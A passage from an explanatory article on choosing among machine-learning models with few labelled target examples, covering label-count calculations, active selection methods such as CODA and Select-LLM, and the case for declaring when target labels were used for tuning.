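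The brain-scan gains may be overstated, because the labelled scans came from the same set that the researchers used to measure accuracy. If those scans also counted towards the final score, a model that got all 25 right and 80% of the other 75 would score 85%. Even a small percentage can also mean labelling many images. Xiong and colleagues point out that 1% of RSNA, one of the chest X-ray collections, is more than 260 images.

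### How many labels two candidates need

Suppose a developer scores candidates A and B on the same *n* random target examples. An example that both get right or both get wrong adds the same amount to each score, so only examples that exactly one candidate gets right can change the difference between the scores.

Let *D* be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the true difference in accuracy, δ. If exactly one candidate is right on a share *d* of examples, the mean of *D*² is *d*, so the variance of *D* is *d* − δ². The measured difference then has a standard error of √((*d* − δ²)/*n*). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so if the measured difference equals δ, the interval excludes zero when

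*n* > 1.96²(*d* − δ²)/δ².

With *d* = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.1475/0.0025, or about 230 labels. If the candidates' accuracies were 85% and 80%, scoring them on separate samples would take about 440 labels for each.

Even with 230 labels, the chance of a clear result is only about 50%, because the measured difference falls below the true one half the time. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

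| Exactly one is right | True difference | Labels for an even chance | Labels for an 80% chance | Informative examples among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 points | 230 | 460 | 70 |
| 15% | 2 points | 1,440 | 2,940 | 440 |
| 15% | 1 point | 5,760 | 11,800 | 1,760 |
| 3% | 1 point | 1,150 | 2,350 | 70 |

The last column shows how much labelling a developer can avoid. In a task with two classes, when two candidates' predictions differ, exactly one is right. The developer can run both candidates on 460 unlabelled inputs and label only the 70 or so on which they disagree. With more classes, both candidates can be wrong even when they disagree, so some of those labels don't help the developer choose between them.

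*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives an exact rule for when to stop labelling a fixed pool of examples. The developer stops when no labels for the remaining examples could change the winner. When two candidates are compared on accuracy, this happens once one candidate's lead in correct predictions exceeds the number of unlabelled examples on which the two disagree. The rule identifies the winner on the pool, which may differ from the winner on the whole target if the pool is small.

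Labelling only the cases where classifiers disagree is not enough if the measure of quality depends on confidence. A hospital may let a classifier decide only its most confident cases and send the rest to a doctor. Two classifiers with identical predictions can then differ in quality if one makes its mistakes with high confidence and the other with low confidence. Kuboyama studied a score that penalises confident errors more heavily. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling the disagreements was always enough to choose by accuracy but never enough to choose by this score. In further tests with image classifiers, finding the exact winner by this score took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels.

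### Why many candidates need more

Confirming that one of 150 candidates is the best requires comparing it with the other 149. If the developer wants a 5% error rate over all these comparisons, a standard correction allows each one an error rate of 5%/149, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.59. With the same five-point difference in every comparison, the number of labels needed rises from 230 to about 760.

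That increase is modest for 149 comparisons, but assuming a five-point lead is optimistic. With many candidates, the runner-up is usually much closer to the best, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Examples that separate A from B may not separate A from C, so the labelled set has to include examples that separate A from every close candidate. The developer can safely skip only the examples on which all the candidates agree, and these become rarer as candidates are added.

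A developer may be satisfied with a candidate within a point of the best. Finding one is easier than identifying the best, because the developer doesn't have to tell the leading candidates apart.

### Labelling the examples that separate the candidates

Active model selection uses the candidates' predictions to decide which example to label next. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, introduced a method called CODA, which works as follows:

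1. Add up all the candidates' predicted probabilities for each target input, and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Compare each candidate with these labels to estimate how often it predicts each class when another class, or the same one, is correct.
3. From these estimates, calculate each candidate's probability of being the best.
4. For every unlabelled input, calculate how much its true label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
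5. Ask a person to label the input with the largest expected reduction, update the estimates, and repeat from step 3.

CODA uses entropy to measure uncertainty about which candidate is best. The entropy is 1 bit if two candidates are equally likely to be the best. A label that shifted the probabilities to 80% and 20%, whichever candidate it favoured, would reduce the entropy to 0.72 bits, while one for an input on which both candidates behave alike would leave it close to 1 bit.

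Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. It found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on over 80%. They report that it needed over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method. CODA had the smallest total selection gap over the first 100 labels on 18 of the 26 tasks.

Sixteen of the tasks involve a shift between source and target. Twelve are transfers between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, and the other four come from WILDS. The table shows the selection gap in points, averaged over five seeds.

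| Target | Source validation | CODA, no labels | 100 random labels | CODA, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture styles, average of 12 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 9.8 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 4.3 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Later satellite images | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Online comments | – | 4.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

On the picture styles, much of CODA's advantage came from the consensus among the candidates. CODA's average gap was 1.1 points both before any labels and after 50. On Camelyon17, the consensus selected poorly, with a gap of 11.3 points, and labels were essential. Randomly chosen labels worked as well as the ones CODA chose. On the satellite images, source validation already selected well, and using 100 randomly chosen labels did worse.

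CODA can also get worse with more labels. On CoLA, which tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical, CODA's gap rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56.0 after 100, because it had switched to a model that always predicts the same class. Kay and colleagues trace this to CODA's assumption that the classes are more balanced than they are. The same assumption hurt CODA on the online comments, where the best model was 98% accurate on the common class and 54% on the rare one.

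### Later tests of active selection

*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on nearly 17,000 trained image classifiers, many produced by programs that AI agents wrote. The classifiers were trained on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, without a deliberate shift. With at most 25 labels, active methods had much smaller selection gaps than scores that use no labels.

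Labelling random examples also did very well, and had the smallest average gap among classifiers from human-designed methods. On one retinal-image task, CODA and an older active method, ModelSelector, both found the best classifier with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels both switched to one about 30% less accurate. The results of random labelling varied more between draws.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether to use every label for training and select with a label-free score, or to keep half the labels for selection. When the selection labels were chosen at random, keeping half raised accuracy by 26.1 points on retinal images and 10.0 on driving scenes, where the label-free score selected badly. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.8 points on the other four datasets. A developer who doesn't know whether a label-free score works on the target therefore risks losing much less accuracy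 by keeping some labels for selection than by using them all for training.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) extended active selection to models that write free text. Its method, Select-LLM, measures how similar the candidates' answers to each query are and picks the query on which the likely best candidates differ most. A person supplies a reference answer to that query, and Select-LLM then raises the probability of being best for candidates whose answers resemble it. The method needs only the candidates' answers, so it also works for models available only through a company's interface.

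Across 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM always needed fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative. The largest reduction was 81.8% for finding the best model and 84.8% for finding a nearly best one, though typical reductions would be smaller. In each test, the best model was the one that scored highest on a fixed pool of 200 to 1,000 queries.

A developer who actively chooses which target examples to label still needs labels on a random sample to estimate the chosen model's accuracy. In the two-candidate example, the labelled examples are all disagreements and A is right on two thirds of them, so its accuracy on those examples is about 67% even if it is 85% on the target data. A fresh random sample also avoids the upward bias from reporting the same score that was used to choose the model.

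### Declaring target labels

Researchers who use target labels to choose hyperparameters, checkpoints or algorithms should say so, even if training uses none. Otherwise a reader may expect the same accuracy without labels. In the medical study, reporting only the oracle result would overstate by about 11 points what a hospital would get using source validation.

Undeclared use of target labels also distorts comparisons between methods, as the IRM results on Colored MNIST illustrate. You et al. add that the same method can get very different results in different papers when model selection is inconsistent. They describe a compromise by the organisers of the VisDA competition, who released a labelled validation set from a third domain. This keeps target labels out of tuning, but the candidates may rank differently on the third domain than on the target.

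*Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a declared protocol. The researchers used unlabelled target images to adapt classifiers of colon tissue to detect cancer in images from the five Camelyon17 hospitals. They chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using a separate labelled set from each hospital, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. They report the size of every set and note that an earlier study had labelled 300 target examples for the same purpose.

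The labelled sets used to choose classifiers held between 38 and 146 images per hospital. For a candidate with 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 percentage points on 38 images and 3.6 on 146. At the hospital with 38 images, one version of the adapted model had a test accuracy of 41.3%, compared with 58.7% for the model before adaptation. So the labels did not prevent a poor choice there, although the adaptation method may also have produced few good candidates.

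The protocol measures how well adaptation works for a hospital that can label a few dozen images. To show what a hospital with no labels would get, the researchers would also have to report the models that a label-free validator selects from the same candidates.
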